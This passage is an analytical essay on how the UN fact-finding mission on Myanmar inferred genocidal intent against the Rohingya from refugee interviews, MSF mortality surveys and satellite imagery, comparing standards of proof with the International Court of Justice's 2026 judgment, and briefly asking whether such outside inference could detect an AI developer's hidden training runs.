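# How the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar inferred genocidal intent, and whether its method could reveal hidden AI training and capabilities

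## The mission, the crime and the standards of proof

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar ("the mission") was an inquiry by three experts into abuses by Myanmar's security forces. The United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of member states, set it up in March 2017. The mission delivered its last findings in September 2019 without having entered the country. Its best-known conclusion was that the army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, warranted an inference of genocidal intent, meaning an intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice in The Hague ("the Court"), which settles disputes between states, found that Myanmar had committed genocide, applying a much stricter standard of proof than the mission had. The Court had never before found that a state had committed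 genocide, as AFP noted in *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026).

### The Rohingya and the events of 2017

Rakhine State runs along Myanmar's western coast up to the border with Bangladesh. Rakhine Buddhists are the majority in the state, but the Rohingya were the majority in its north before the exodus of 2017. Most Rohingya have no nationality. Myanmar bases belonging on a list of 135 "national races" that excludes them, and people in Myanmar generally call them "Bengali", a word that marks them as foreigners. The mission's main report, the *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), describes how this affected their daily lives. Rohingya needed authorisation to travel between villages and to marry, the authorities restricted how many children they could have, and their children did not have equal access to birth registration.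 Violence in 2012 displaced more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. Six years later, 128,000 Rohingya and Kaman (another Muslim minority) still lived in camps and other sites that they could not freely leave.

An armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), grew out of that violence and the repression that followed. On 9 October 2016 it attacked three border police posts, and nine officers died. In response, Myanmar's armed forces, the Tatmadaw, led what the authorities called "clearance operations", and some 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

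The second round was far larger. In the early hours of 25 August 2017, ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts across northern Rakhine, killing twelve members of the security forces. A small number of leaders had some training and firearms. Most attackers were untrained villagers with sticks and knives, and a few had homemade explosives. Within hours the Tatmadaw launched new clearance operations, which spread over the following weeks to hundreds of villages in Maungdaw, Buthidaung and Rathedaung townships.

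The mission found the operations strikingly similar across locations. Soldiers, frequently with police and often with local Rakhine men, attacked a village early in the morning, fired into houses and at people in the open, and set fire to buildings. In Min Gyi, also known as Tula Toli, the attackers gathered the inhabitants, separated out the men and boys and killed them. They took women and girls to nearby houses, raped them, and locked and burned the houses. The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths across the region conservative, and it counted at least 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, about 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh. The Court's judgment gives a figure of more than 700,000, which covers only those who fled in 2017.

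ARSA also committed serious abuses, killing dozens of suspected informers and burning a Rakhine village. The mission confirmed the killing of up to 100 Hindus at Kha Maung Seik but could not confirm who was responsible.

Myanmar denies genocide and describes the whole campaign as counter-terrorism against ARSA. Myanmar and the mission agree on how the violence of 25 August began, but they disagree about what the army was trying to achieve in its response. Neither satellites nor refugees could observe that aim directly.

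### An inquiry from outside the country

The Human Rights Council created the mission through resolution 34/22 on 24 March 2017, five months before the events it is best known for investigating. The Council's president appointed Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia as chair, with Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia as members. They had a small core staff of a coordinator, a team leader and five human rights officers, along with advisers on law, military affairs, sexual violence and security, and some language and administrative support.

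The resolution required the mission to establish "the facts and circumstances" of alleged recent violations by the security forces, in particular in Rakhine State, so that perpetrators could be held to account. It listed examples such as torture, rape, unlawful killings and forced displacement, but not genocide. The mission treated the list as illustrative and considered itself free to examine the full range of violations. It decided to cover events since 2011 in Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States. Because the mandate included accountability, the mission also set out to identify perpetrators.

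Myanmar never let the mission into the country. The mission wrote to the government asking for access on 4 September 2017, 17 November 2017 and 29 January 2018, and sent a detailed list of questions on 27 March 2018. It asked to meet Myanmar's diplomats each time its members travelled to Geneva. Before publication it sent the government its draft findings and invited corrections. The mission had some informal contact with the government but received no official reply to any of this. When it presented its report in September 2018, Myanmar's representative told the UN Human Rights Council that the country rejected the mission altogether, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue* (2018). A draft Council resolution that month urged Myanmar to grant "full, unrestricted and unmonitored access" (UN Human Rights Council, 2018).

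The mission therefore had to gather all its evidence from outside Myanmar. Its members travelled to Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United Kingdom, and the mission conducted 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses. It also obtained satellite images and authenticated documents, photographs and videos. It could not inspect burned villages, open graves or ask battalions for their written orders. If the Tatmadaw had records that supported its own account, the mission did not see those either, and it had to rely on public statements for the army's side.

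### What turns a killing into genocide

The Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide (1948), which Myanmar ratified in 1956, defines the crime in its Article II. Genocide means any one of five kinds of act:

- killing members of the group;
- causing serious bodily or mental harm to members of the group;
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, wholly or partly;
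- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly transferring children of the group to another group.

To count as genocide, the act must also be committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "in whole or in part" and "as such". The mission found that the Rohingya are a protected group and that the security forces had committed the first four kinds of act against them.

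The intent is a separate element, and each part of the definition narrows it. "Destroy" means physical or biological destruction, as Legal Action Worldwide, a legal aid organisation, explains in its guide to the case, so an aim to expel a population or erase its culture is not enough. "In part" means a substantial part. "As such" means that the perpetrator attacks people because they belong to the group. The definition sets no minimum death toll, so a small massacre can be genocide, and a campaign that kills many thousands can fall outside the definition if the perpetrators had a different aim.

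Without genocidal intent, the same acts are still among the gravest crimes. The mission found crimes against humanity in Rakhine State, including murder, rape and persecution, and considered that much of the conduct would also qualify as war crimes. Neither category requires proof of an aim to destroy a group. The dispute over intent is therefore about which crime Myanmar's forces committed, since the evidence the mission gathered left no serious possibility that they were innocent.

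Intent is hard to prove because it is a state of mind, and those who have it seldom write it down. Suppose one commander wants to kill every Rohingya in his district, while another wants to drive them all into Bangladesh and will kill as many as that takes. If both order their men to burn villages and shoot, an investigator who arrives later, or who only meets the survivors, finds the same burned villages and much the same testimony. An army's intent is even harder to prove, because thousands of people act with mixed motives on orders that an outsider has not read.

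Courts therefore usually infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, meaning a set of similar acts across places and times that may show a common purpose. The Court allows this only if the intent is the "only reasonable inference" from the evidence. If a wish to drive people out, without any wish to destroy them, could reasonably explain the pattern, the inference fails. The mission reasoned similarly. It drew on indicators such as commanders' words and the scale and organisation of the violence, and it considered other possible inferences and discounted them as unreasonable.

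The mission and the Court also differ in whose intent they consider. The mission focused on individuals and named six generals as priority subjects for investigation and prosecution, beginning with the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The Court, which cannot try individuals, decides whether a state bears responsibility. A state does if its army or another of its organs commits the acts with the required intent.

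### Four standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how convinced someone must be before stating a conclusion. The mission used "reasonable grounds", the usual standard of UN fact-finding bodies. The mission considered this standard met when it had enough reliable first-hand information, in line with whatever else it knew, for an "ordinarily prudent person" to have good reason to believe that an event or a series of similar acts had happened. It could be met even if another sensible person would hold back from that conclusion.

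The *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) sets out the mission's working rules. For an individual incident, the mission wanted at least one credible first-hand source and a second, independent credible source to corroborate it. For a pattern, it wanted several first-hand sources. It relaxed the rule for torture and sexual violence, where a second source often did not exist. In those cases it accepted a single credible account if the account fitted what was known of the incident or of similar incidents nearby, and matched what the interviewer could see, such as scars. This exception is humane and probably unavoidable, but slightly circular, because an account could be accepted for fitting a pattern and then count as further evidence of that pattern.

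The mission stated openly that its standard is lower than the one criminal courts use. Two other standards lie between them.

| Standard | What it demands | What a finding at this level is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Enough reliable, consistent information for a prudent person to reach the conclusion | Opening investigations, identifying suspects, preserving evidence |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | Deciding ordinary civil disputes |
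| Fully conclusive evidence | The judges are "fully convinced" | Holding a state responsible for a charge as grave as genocide |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt of guilt remains | Convicting and punishing a person |

Only the balance of probabilities can be expressed as a number, a probability above 50 per cent. In practice, the two highest standards differ little except in the consequences of the finding. Myanmar's lawyers told the Court in January 2026 that the two are effectively the same for a charge of genocide.

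The standards of proof differ because the consequences of a finding differ. The mission concluded that it had enough information "to warrant the investigation and prosecution of senior officials", so that a competent court could determine their liability. A mistake at that stage leads investigators to pursue a case that later collapses, which wastes resources and is painful for those named, but can be corrected. A judgment of the International Court of Justice is final and cannot be appealed, as Human Rights Watch explained in *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). It can oblige a state to change its laws, take back refugees and pay compensation.

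Myanmar argued that because the mission had applied a lower standard of proof, "no reliance can be placed" on its findings in a court that requires fully conclusive evidence. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), a commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, called this argument rhetorically powerful but conceptually unstable. It proposed that the Court use the mission's work for patterns, corroboration and leads, and weigh it together with other evidence. That seems right, because a refugee's account of a massacre does not become less reliable when the person recording it needs less evidence to be convinced. But the lower standard allowed the mission to stop gathering evidence sooner than a court would like, so judges can reuse its material but cannot simply adopt its conclusions.

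For example, the mission concluded on reasonable grounds that Myanmar had committed one of the five acts, imposing measures intended to prevent Rohingya births. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the Court examined the same kind of act and held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved it, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment.

### From the first report to the judgment

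The Gambia, a small West African state, brought the case to the Court on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. No state that had suffered no injury itself had previously sued under the Genocide Convention, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy organisation, pointed out. The main dates are these:

- 24 August 2018: date of the advance version of the mission's main report, with the inference of genocidal intent. The final version followed on 12 September.
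- 17 September 2018: date of the detailed findings, 444 pages with the full factual and legal analysis.
- September 2019: the mission reports for the last time. By then it was preparing its evidence for transfer to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar ("the Mechanism"), a UN body that builds case files for courts.
- 11 November 2019: The Gambia files its case.
- 23 January 2020: the Court orders Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence.
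- July 2022: the Court rejects Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction.
- 12 to 29 January 2026: the Court hears the parties and five witnesses and experts.
- 19 November 2026: the Court finds, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar committed genocide.

An AI developer could likewise hide a training run from those entitled to know of it, or not report a system's capabilities. An investigator without access would then have to rely on evidence available from outside, as the mission did. The question is whether inferences from such evidence could support a finding, and to which of the four standards of proof.

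## What the refugee interviews established

More than 600 of the mission's 875 interviews dealt with the violence in Rakhine State after 25 August 2017. The mission's findings about who did what inside the villages rest mainly on these interviews, because photographs and satellite images could rarely show it.

### How the mission chose and checked its witnesses

A team from the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar went to Bangladesh as soon as the exodus began, and staff kept returning for several weeks at a time until July 2018. They chose some interviewees at random by visiting different parts of a refugee camp unannounced. They gave priority to the latest arrivals, and looked for particular people when they needed to check an incident. The mission did not depend on any single organisation to find witnesses. It avoided people who had already spoken to a journalist or another organisation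 where possible, and asked about this before each interview. People who have told a story many times tend to settle on one version, and may have learned what questioners want to hear.

Nearly 40 per cent of the interviewees were women. Most interviews took place face to face and in private, with "a trusted, professional interpreter" where the interviewer needed one. In describing its method, the mission mentions no separate check of the translations. Its database holds summary records of the interviews, which are less useful to a court than recordings or signed statements.

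The mission required two sources for each incident, at least one of them first-hand. First-hand sources included victims, eyewitnesses, close relatives, perpetrators and former officials with direct knowledge, as well as authenticated images and documents. The second source could be someone who had heard the story directly from a person they knew, or a summary of testimony by a human rights organisation that the mission trusted. For the major village attacks, the mission went further and required several eyewitnesses.

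Interviewers also weighed each person's interests, possible biases, age and trauma, where they had been standing, and why they wanted to talk. The mission judged a witness's honesty separately from the accuracy of the account, because an honest person can be wrong about what happened.

### Min Gyi, 30 August 2017

About 4,300 Rohingya and 400 ethnic Rakhine lived in Min Gyi. A river surrounds it on three sides, and two other groups of villages, Wet Kyein and Pa Da Kar Ywar Thit, lie across the water to the east. The government reported ARSA attacks nearby on 25 and 26 August, and witnesses heard gunfire on those dates.

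Soldiers attacked the villages across the river first, between 26 and 29 August. A man who fled Wet Kyein said that a bullet went through his thigh and killed the three-year-old son he was carrying. The owner of a medical shop said he had treated at least 20 people with gunshot wounds. Some of those who escaped crossed to Min Gyi, where the village chairman, an ethnic Rakhine, told people that soldiers would come but would not harm them. The mission cites twelve interviews as evidence that he said this.

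On 30 August, between eight and nine in the morning, soldiers entered Min Gyi from the north with police and armed men from the Rakhine and other minorities. Many villagers ran to a large sandbank by the river, where the soldiers trapped them. People on the sandbank said the soldiers separated the men from the women and children, shot the men and used knives on those still alive. A man who escaped by jumping into the river saw bodies floating past and heard shooting and screaming from the bank behind him. On the far side, a group of men pulled dozens of bodies out of the water. Women the soldiers had taken to houses in the village described rape, the killing of the children with them, and fire. Another man came back later to collect his family's bodies and found only burned remains.

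These witnesses saw different parts of the same morning's events from different places. Men on the far bank could not see into the houses and did not claim to. If the story had simply spread through the camps, more people would probably have described the same few scenes. The mission's footnotes also show how widely the accounts agreed on each point.

| What people described at Min Gyi | Interviews the mission cites |
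|---|---|
| Soldiers and villagers put bodies in pits and burned them | 20 |
| Soldiers took women and girls to houses in groups | 18 |
| Soldiers locked the houses and set them on fire | 17 |
| Soldiers systematically killed the men on the sandbank | 13 |
| A helicopter flew over the village | 13 |
| Soldiers separated the men from the women and children | 10 |
| Soldiers raped women in the houses | 6 |
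| The helicopter landed in the Rakhine village | 5 |
| Soldiers threw small children into the river | 5 |
| The helicopter delivered petrol | 4 |
| Soldiers threw children onto a fire | 2 |

These numbers show how many interviewees agreed about an event, but some of them may have been repeating what a relative saw. Fewer interviewees described the rapes than the burning of the houses, as one would expect when few of the women survived.

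One woman's scars allowed the mission to check her account without relying on memory. She said she had woken on the floor of a burning house as burning material fell on her. The scars ran down her right side, from her forehead to her leg, and the mission's forensic analysis found that they were consistent with a person lying with that side up.

Rohingya volunteers in the camps compiled a list of at least 750 dead, including at least 400 residents of Min Gyi and others who had sought safety there. The mission called this information credible but could not verify the full list. It was also less sure which soldiers had carried out the attack. Everyone it interviewed blamed the Tatmadaw, but the shoulder badge of the army's Western Command comes up in only two of the interviews it cites. Others described helmeted men in camouflage. The mission "believes" these men belonged to the 99th Light Infantry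 Division, partly on the word of outside sources. Across the river, someone had burned the homes of the Mro minority. The government blamed ARSA, which the mission found credible but could not confirm.

The mission presented the rest as fact: the separation, the killing of people soldiers already held, the rapes and the burning. Satellite images confirmed the burning but could not show the killings.

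### From single villages to a pattern

Min Gyi is one of six villages or areas where the mission reconstructed events in detail. Through several interviews and other information, it verified similar operations in 54 locations altogether, and it had first-hand accounts from another 22. These locations provide a broad base of evidence, but they are far fewer than the 392 villages that satellite images showed wholly or partly destroyed.

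Maung Nu is the clearest case of soldiers killing captive men. About 200 people had taken shelter there in a compound whose owners were known for good relations with the security forces. On 27 August soldiers locked the women and children in the smaller houses. They tied up the men and boys, using the women's headscarves when they ran out of rope, and killed them in the courtyard and on scrubland nearby. The volunteers' list for this attack has 82 names, all but one of them male, and 28 of the dead were under 18.

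At Inn Din on 1 September, soldiers picked ten men out of a crowd of several hundred on a beach, and the ten were dead the next day. At Chut Pyin, soldiers led away 57 men, mostly teachers and other educated people, and nobody has seen them since.

This did not happen everywhere. At Gu Dar Pyin, soldiers came in from three sides and fired at people as they ran, while armed Rakhine men killed the wounded. In Koe Tan Kauk, elderly and disabled people burned to death in homes they could not leave. The mission wrote that many of the other mass killings seemed "less organized". In each village, armed attackers targeted residents without distinguishing fighters from civilians, then set fires. They separated out the men in some of the worst cases, but not as a fixed procedure.

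The mission found mass gang rape, with several attackers and several victims in one incident, in at least ten village tracts between 25 August and mid-September. Soldiers took women and girls to large houses, to woods near the villages or to military and police compounds. Of the rapes that the mission corroborated, 80 per cent were gang rapes, and the Tatmadaw committed 82 per cent of those, but the mission did not say how many incidents these percentages were based on. It also received credible reports of sexual violence against men and boys but could not determine the scale.

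The mission accepted a single credible account of rape where no second source existed, so physical evidence is more important for these findings. Interviewers and UN doctors could still see bite marks on survivors months later, and forensic analysis supported several accounts. Many others probably stayed silent for fear of stigma. The mission also drew conclusions about the purpose of the rapes, but those depend on its wider reasoning about intent.

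Soldiers killed some children in indiscriminate fire and others deliberately. In some incidents they killed a child and left the parents alive. Witnesses from different villages also described soldiers pushing children back into burning houses or throwing infants into rivers.

Soldiers also attacked people as they fled. They fired on groups at river crossings, on crowds waiting by the Naf River, which forms part of the border, and on boats already heading for Bangladesh. One man said that soldiers had killed 25 people around him at the Naf in mid-September. Medical staff in Bangladesh reported that many patients had bullet wounds from behind, which is consistent with soldiers shooting them as they ran away.

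But some soldiers let people go. One refugee told the mission that soldiers had surrounded his group of about 200 and offered to let them leave if they promised never to come back. On other occasions soldiers fired near people at the border, apparently without hitting anyone, and the mission thought the soldiers meant to frighten the Rohingya out of the country. These accounts fit an aim of expelling the Rohingya more easily than an aim of destroying them.

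### Counting the dead

Nobody has made a full count of the dead. Soldiers burned, buried or removed many of the bodies, Myanmar's 2014 census left out the Rohingya, and the mission could not obtain the authorities' household lists.

The best statistical evidence comes from six surveys that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organisation, carried out in refugee settlements in Bangladesh in November 2017. *Rohingya crisis in Bangladesh* (2017) pools their results. MSF chose 905 households in the northern settlements by simple random sampling and 1,529 in the southern ones by systematic sampling. The heads of these 2,434 households described families totalling 11,426 people and gave the date, place and cause of each death between 27 May and 30 October.

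Families reported 56 deaths in the three months before 25 August, which served as the baseline, 280 in the 31 days from 25 August, and 35 in the five weeks after that. Weighted by settlement size, the death rate rose about thirteenfold, from 0.60 to 8.02 per 10,000 people per day. Forgetting cannot easily explain this rise, because people who forget older deaths should report the most deaths in the latest period, when the rate in fact fell sharply.

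MSF then worked out a total in two steps:

- The dead of the first month made up 2.26 per cent of the population. Applied to the 503,698 newly arrived refugees in the surveyed settlements, this gives 11,393 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9,425 to 13,759.
- Violence caused 71.7 per cent of those deaths, which gives 8,170 violent deaths, with an interval of 6,759 to 9,867.

The second interval is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats 71.7 per cent as exact, when that figure also comes from the sample. MSF used the bottom of the range in public. Its *No one was left* (2018) gives a figure of at least 6,700 violent deaths, including at least 730 children under five.

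The true number was probably higher. The sample could not include families that soldiers had killed entirely or people still in Myanmar. The surveyed settlements also held only about 80 per cent of the new arrivals. If the rest had lost relatives at the same rate, violent deaths in the first month would come to roughly 10,150.

The mission compared MSF's estimate with the volunteers' lists from all the villages, which named 9,208 people as killed and another 1,358 as missing. It could not verify those lists either, but the totals were close and broadly matched its own information. It concluded that an estimate of "up to 10,000 deaths" was conservative. This seems fair, although "up to" sets no minimum and the lower end of MSF's range is below 10,000. The International State Crime Initiative, a research centre at Queen Mary University of London, put the toll at 22,000 to 25,000. The Tatmadaw's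 own figure was 520, about a thirteenth of MSF's lowest estimate of violent deaths, and it described 376 of those people as ARSA terrorists.

The breakdown by cause is less stable than the total. The mission quoted MSF's survey of the two southern settlements, which attributed 18.4 per cent of deaths to beatings, but in the pooled results beatings caused 5.0 per cent of violent deaths. Shooting was the largest cause in the pooled data, at 69.4 per cent.

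### Whom the mission could not hear

The mission acknowledged that it had mostly met the "walking wounded", people fit enough to survive the journey. Neighbours who did not make the journey would probably have added to the recorded harm, so this bias leads to an undercount of deaths. Relying on refugees could also make the army's conduct look more uniform than it was. Refugees came disproportionately from places that soldiers had attacked, and a Rohingya village that the army passed by would have produced fewer witnesses.

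The mission believed that entering Myanmar would not necessarily have produced more reliable information, because people there feared reprisals for talking. That is a good answer for testimony, but access would also have let investigators examine graves and visit villages that were still standing. MSF's surveys help a little more because MSF chose households at random rather than for their stories, but they also covered only people in Bangladesh.

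In its final year, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar also interviewed people outside the Rohingya community, from the Rakhine, Mro and Khumi ethnic groups. It reported in 2019 that they had supported its findings on the "targeted and violent nature" of the operations. Members of these groups had taken part in some of the attacks, so their communities had little to gain from confirming the Rohingya account.

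Rumour is harder to rule out, because refugees had often walked for days in groups before any interviewer met them, and survivors of the same village could compare memories in the camps. Early interviews reduced the risk. Shortly after she reached Bangladesh in September 2017, the wife of one of the ten men from Inn Din described how soldiers had separated them. This was five months before the news agency Reuters published its investigation of the killings. The mission also had forensic specialists examine photographs of the injuries of more than 50 people it had interviewed, along with medical records in some cases. Most of the injuries supported the person's account, a few were inconclusive, and one undermined it.

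Such checks are better at exposing invented attacks than borrowed details. A bullet wound can confirm that someone shot a woman as she ran, but not what the soldier shouted. To protect its witnesses, the mission kept their names and full accounts confidential, so outsiders cannot test the details. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses at the time, either. Ko Ko Hlaing, speaking for Myanmar at the Court's hearings in January 2026, called the mission's report a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch's *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar* (2026). Three eyewitnesses from attacked villages testified in closed session at those hearings, which also examined the attacks on Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu, according to the Mechanism's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026).

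The mission had no good way to make up for the lack of testimony from perpetrators. It spoke to some former officials but to no serving official or soldier. Refugees could say what soldiers did and sometimes what they said, but not what orders they had received. Even the remarks they reported suggest different aims. A woman whom soldiers gang-raped along with her sister recalled one soldier saying, "We are going to kill Rohingya." Another refugee, on the way to the Naf River, met soldiers who said, "Go quickly to Bangladesh, otherwise we will kill you."

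## What satellite images could and could not show

Few refugees had seen much beyond their own village and the route to the border, so the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar used satellite images to learn how far the destruction extended. UNOSAT, the satellite programme of the United Nations Institute for Training and Research, analysed the images. Myanmar kept investigators out of Rakhine State but could not stop commercial satellites from photographing it.

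### How UNOSAT found and dated the damage

UNOSAT worked mainly from pictures that four commercial satellites took between 31 August 2017 and March 2018. Each pixel covered a patch of ground 31 to 50 centimetres wide, according to the map of damaged settlements that UNOSAT (2018) made for the mission. A house five metres wide therefore spans ten or more pixels, while a person seen from above fills one or two. At this resolution analysts can count roofs, but they cannot identify a soldier or a petrol can.

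The basic method is to compare two satellite images of the same place. If the earlier one shows roofs and the later one shows dark patches where they stood, often with scorched trees around them, fire destroyed the houses between the two dates. A shorter gap between the images dates the destruction more precisely. UNOSAT (2017) compared images from 25 September and 1 October and found about 20 hectares of newly destroyed structures, in addition to the 2,300 hectares it had already identified, which dates the new damage to within six days.

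The gap between images was much longer at Ah Htet Pyu Ma, a village that ARSA burned. The mission's main report dates the fire to 25 August, but its eyewitness said that ARSA set it after the Rakhine residents fled on 26 August. The mission's two images, from 23 May and 16 September, fit either date.

Heat sensors can narrow the interval because they pick up a fire while it is burning. MODIS and VIIRS, two such instruments on American environmental satellites, have pixels hundreds of metres wide, so a detection shows that something was on fire in or near a village at a certain time, but not whether it was a building, or which one. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported the first detections in the early afternoon of 25 August in Koe Tan Kauk, hours after the ARSA attacks. Three weeks into the operations, Human Rights Watch's *Satellite-Based Damage Assessment of Villages in Rakhine State, Burma*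 (2017) listed 35 villages where detailed images showed extensive damage and another 26 with only heat detections.

The operations began during the monsoon, when cloud can hide both houses and fires from satellites. Sensors detected 144 fires in four weeks in an area where UNOSAT thought more than 160 towns were affected, and UNOSAT (2017) warned that the fire count was probably too low. On 14 September, Human Rights Watch put the number of burned villages at 62. After the cloud cleared on 16 September, Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* described 214 as almost totally destroyed. Most of that increase probably came from the clearer view, not from two more days of burning.

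The mission's map therefore carries a warning that its dates show when analysts detected damage, not when the damage happened. The mission did not always follow this warning. It wrote that 20 per cent of the destruction, more than 7,000 structures, occurred after 16 September. UNOSAT had found about 30,800 destroyed structures in that day's images, out of an eventual total of 37,700, so about 6,900 were detected later. But clouds covered around 1,700 of these on 16 September, and UNOSAT thought that they had probably burned already. Without them, the later share falls to about 5,200 structures, or 14 per cent.

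### How much was destroyed

UNOSAT matched the damage to a list of 993 settlements in the three townships of northern Rakhine and found 392 damaged or destroyed by March 2018.

| Township | Settlements | Damaged or destroyed | Share | More than 90 per cent destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maungdaw | 399 | 277 | 69% | 156 |
| Buthidaung | 371 | 96 | 26% | 7 |
| Rathedaung | 223 | 19 | 9% | 15 |
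| All three | 993 | 392 | 39% | 178 |

The total includes settlements with very different levels of damage. In Buthidaung, 71 of the 96 affected settlements lost less than half their buildings. Only the 178 settlements in the last column come close to the description in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, which wrote that almost 400 Rohingya villages had burned to the ground.

UNOSAT's list also included the settlements of other ethnic groups, which mostly survived, so the share of Rohingya villages that suffered damage must have been higher than 39 per cent. Aung San Suu Kyi, who led Myanmar's civilian government as State Counsellor, said on 19 September 2017 that more than half of the Muslim villages in Rakhine remained intact, as The Japan Times (2017) reported. By March 2018 this was certainly false for Maungdaw, where only 122 settlements of any group had escaped damage.

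UNOSAT reached its figure of 37,700 destroyed structures by counting them in a sample of representative areas and using a simple linear regression to estimate the number in the rest of the damaged zones. It put the error at about 10 per cent, which gives a range of roughly 33,900 to 41,500, and noted that nobody had yet checked the results on the ground. The main report of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar says "at least 37,700", although that number is the middle of the range rather than the minimum.

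The UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2019) gives an estimate of 40,600 for April 2019. The rise is smaller than the error in the earlier figure, so pictures of particular villages are better evidence that the destruction continued.

### Burned villages beside intact ones

In at least 22 locations, the mission found burned Rohingya settlements in the same village tract (a set of neighbouring villages) as untouched settlements of other groups. Most of Inn Din's Rohingya hamlets had burned by 9 October 2017, while Pae Youne, immediately to the west, was intact. Pae Youne is a "model village", which a government ministry developed for the officially recognised "national races". In Tha Pyay Taw, a small settlement with a Buddhist pagoda survived in the middle of three villages that were completely gone.

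Satellite images do not show ethnicity, so the mission inferred it from the buildings. Evenly spaced rows of iron-roofed houses near a pagoda usually meant an ethnic Rakhine settlement, and irregular clusters of thatched houses usually meant a Rohingya one. In some mixed villages, such as Zay Di Pyin, refugees confirmed who had lived in the burned part.

The images suggest that people set the fires deliberately, although the same clues also allow an innocent explanation. Crowded thatched houses catch fire more easily than well-spaced ones with iron roofs, so a fire that nobody aimed at anyone could, in principle, have left the same picture. But images from 5 September show separate fires at Hla Poe Kaung and Maung Hna Ma, with no sign of one fire spreading from house to house. Elsewhere, clusters of buildings burned while the vegetation around them survived, and all this happened in the rainy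 season. Ah Htet Pyu Ma shows that Rakhine houses could also burn when somebody set fire to them, because its orderly northern half, with the better buildings typical of Rakhine settlements, burned along with its southern half, which was probably Rohingya.

A full count would strengthen the evidence for selective burning. The mission wrote that Rakhine hamlets survived in "a large majority of village tracts", but it did not say how many Rohingya and non-Rohingya settlements existed or how many of each burned. Some of the 601 undamaged settlements were Rohingya villages. The 22 locations show that selective burning happened in many places, but not how consistently the attackers burned Rohingya settlements and spared others.

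### Burning after the operations had officially ended

In her speech of 19 September, Aung San Suu Kyi also said that the clearance operations had ended on 5 September. But cloud-free satellite images of Goke Pi, in Buthidaung, show every building still standing on 25 September and a large number burned by 11 October. Human Rights Watch counted at least 66 villages burned after 5 September. It later found building destruction in 40 villages in October and November. Human Rights Watch (2017) noted that dozens of buildings burned in the same week that Myanmar and Bangladesh signed an agreement on returning the refugees. The mission's own staff, on the Bangladeshi side of the border, photographed large plumes of smoke on 15 and 17 September.

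These dates weaken the army's account of a campaign against ARSA. The mission found no credible information about clashes in September, and ARSA declared a one-month ceasefire on 10 September. No ARSA attack took place at Goke Pi, and it is hard to see what military purpose its houses could have served by October.

The dates alone do not show who lit the fires. Interviewees said soldiers and Rakhine men came back to burn villages they had already attacked, but the mission also heard about attacks by Rakhine civilians alone. One refugee said the Rakhine chairman of his village tract had told him that the army had given them responsibility for protecting the country from Rohingya. If that is true, the army encouraged some attacks that its soldiers did not carry out.

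Without witnesses, the cause of a fire can be uncertain. A partly cloudy image from 9 April 2018 shows a new eight-kilometre band of scorched trees, vegetation and houses in northern Maungdaw. The mission presented it as further destruction but cited no testimony about it. April is in the dry season, and a fire that spread naturally could leave a band like that.

### Bulldozers and new houses

Images from November 2017 onward show a different kind of damage, as heavy machinery removed the remains of villages along with their trees. By March 2018 the mission had identified at least 78 villages with signs of demolition or clearance. Fire had completely destroyed 50 of them and partly destroyed the other 28.

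Myin Hlut, on the southern coast of Maungdaw, is the clearest example. On 9 January 2018 it still had intact houses next to the burned ones. By 13 February only bare ground remained. In five village tracts, the mission found that machines had removed buildings that had survived the fires, so the need to clear dangerous ruins does not fully explain the demolition.

New construction followed quickly, and the mission examined images of 36 villages where it had taken place. In 13, the new structures stood on land that had burned and then been cleared. In the other 23, they stood nearby, mostly in the surrounding fields. Some were security posts and others were houses. In *Rohingya crisis*, The Daily Star described the mission's images of Thit Tone Nar Gwa Son, which showed intact houses in May 2017 and burned houses, cleared ground and new construction by February 2018. A government list assigned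 86 new houses near there to members of the Mro minority.

The government acknowledged that it was responsible for the clearance, so investigators did not need refugees' testimony to establish this. Myanmar's ambassador told the UN Human Rights Council that bulldozing was part of preparing for the refugees' return. Only the purpose was in dispute, and the best evidence on that is the government's building plan. Of the nearly 800 houses planned in about 26 villages, 22 (roughly 3 per cent) were for Rohingya. At Min Gyi, where soldiers had killed hundreds of people, the plan allocated 73 houses to ethnic Rakhine. A senior state official also said that returning refugees would not be entitled to go back to their original villages.

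The government built two reception centres and a camp for returnees, so it had not ruled out all returns. But the plan shows that it meant other people to live on much of the land. This could be evidence of an intent to destroy the Rohingya or only to keep them out, depending on the wider argument about intent. The clearance also removed graves and other physical evidence, which no later inspection could recover. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar later prepared a separate report on the destruction and seizure of Rohingya property and shared it with both sides in the case before the Court.

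### From a burned roof to a purpose

Evidence about Kyauk Pan Du, a village tract in southern Maungdaw, supports nearly every step from seeing that a building was damaged to concluding why someone destroyed it.

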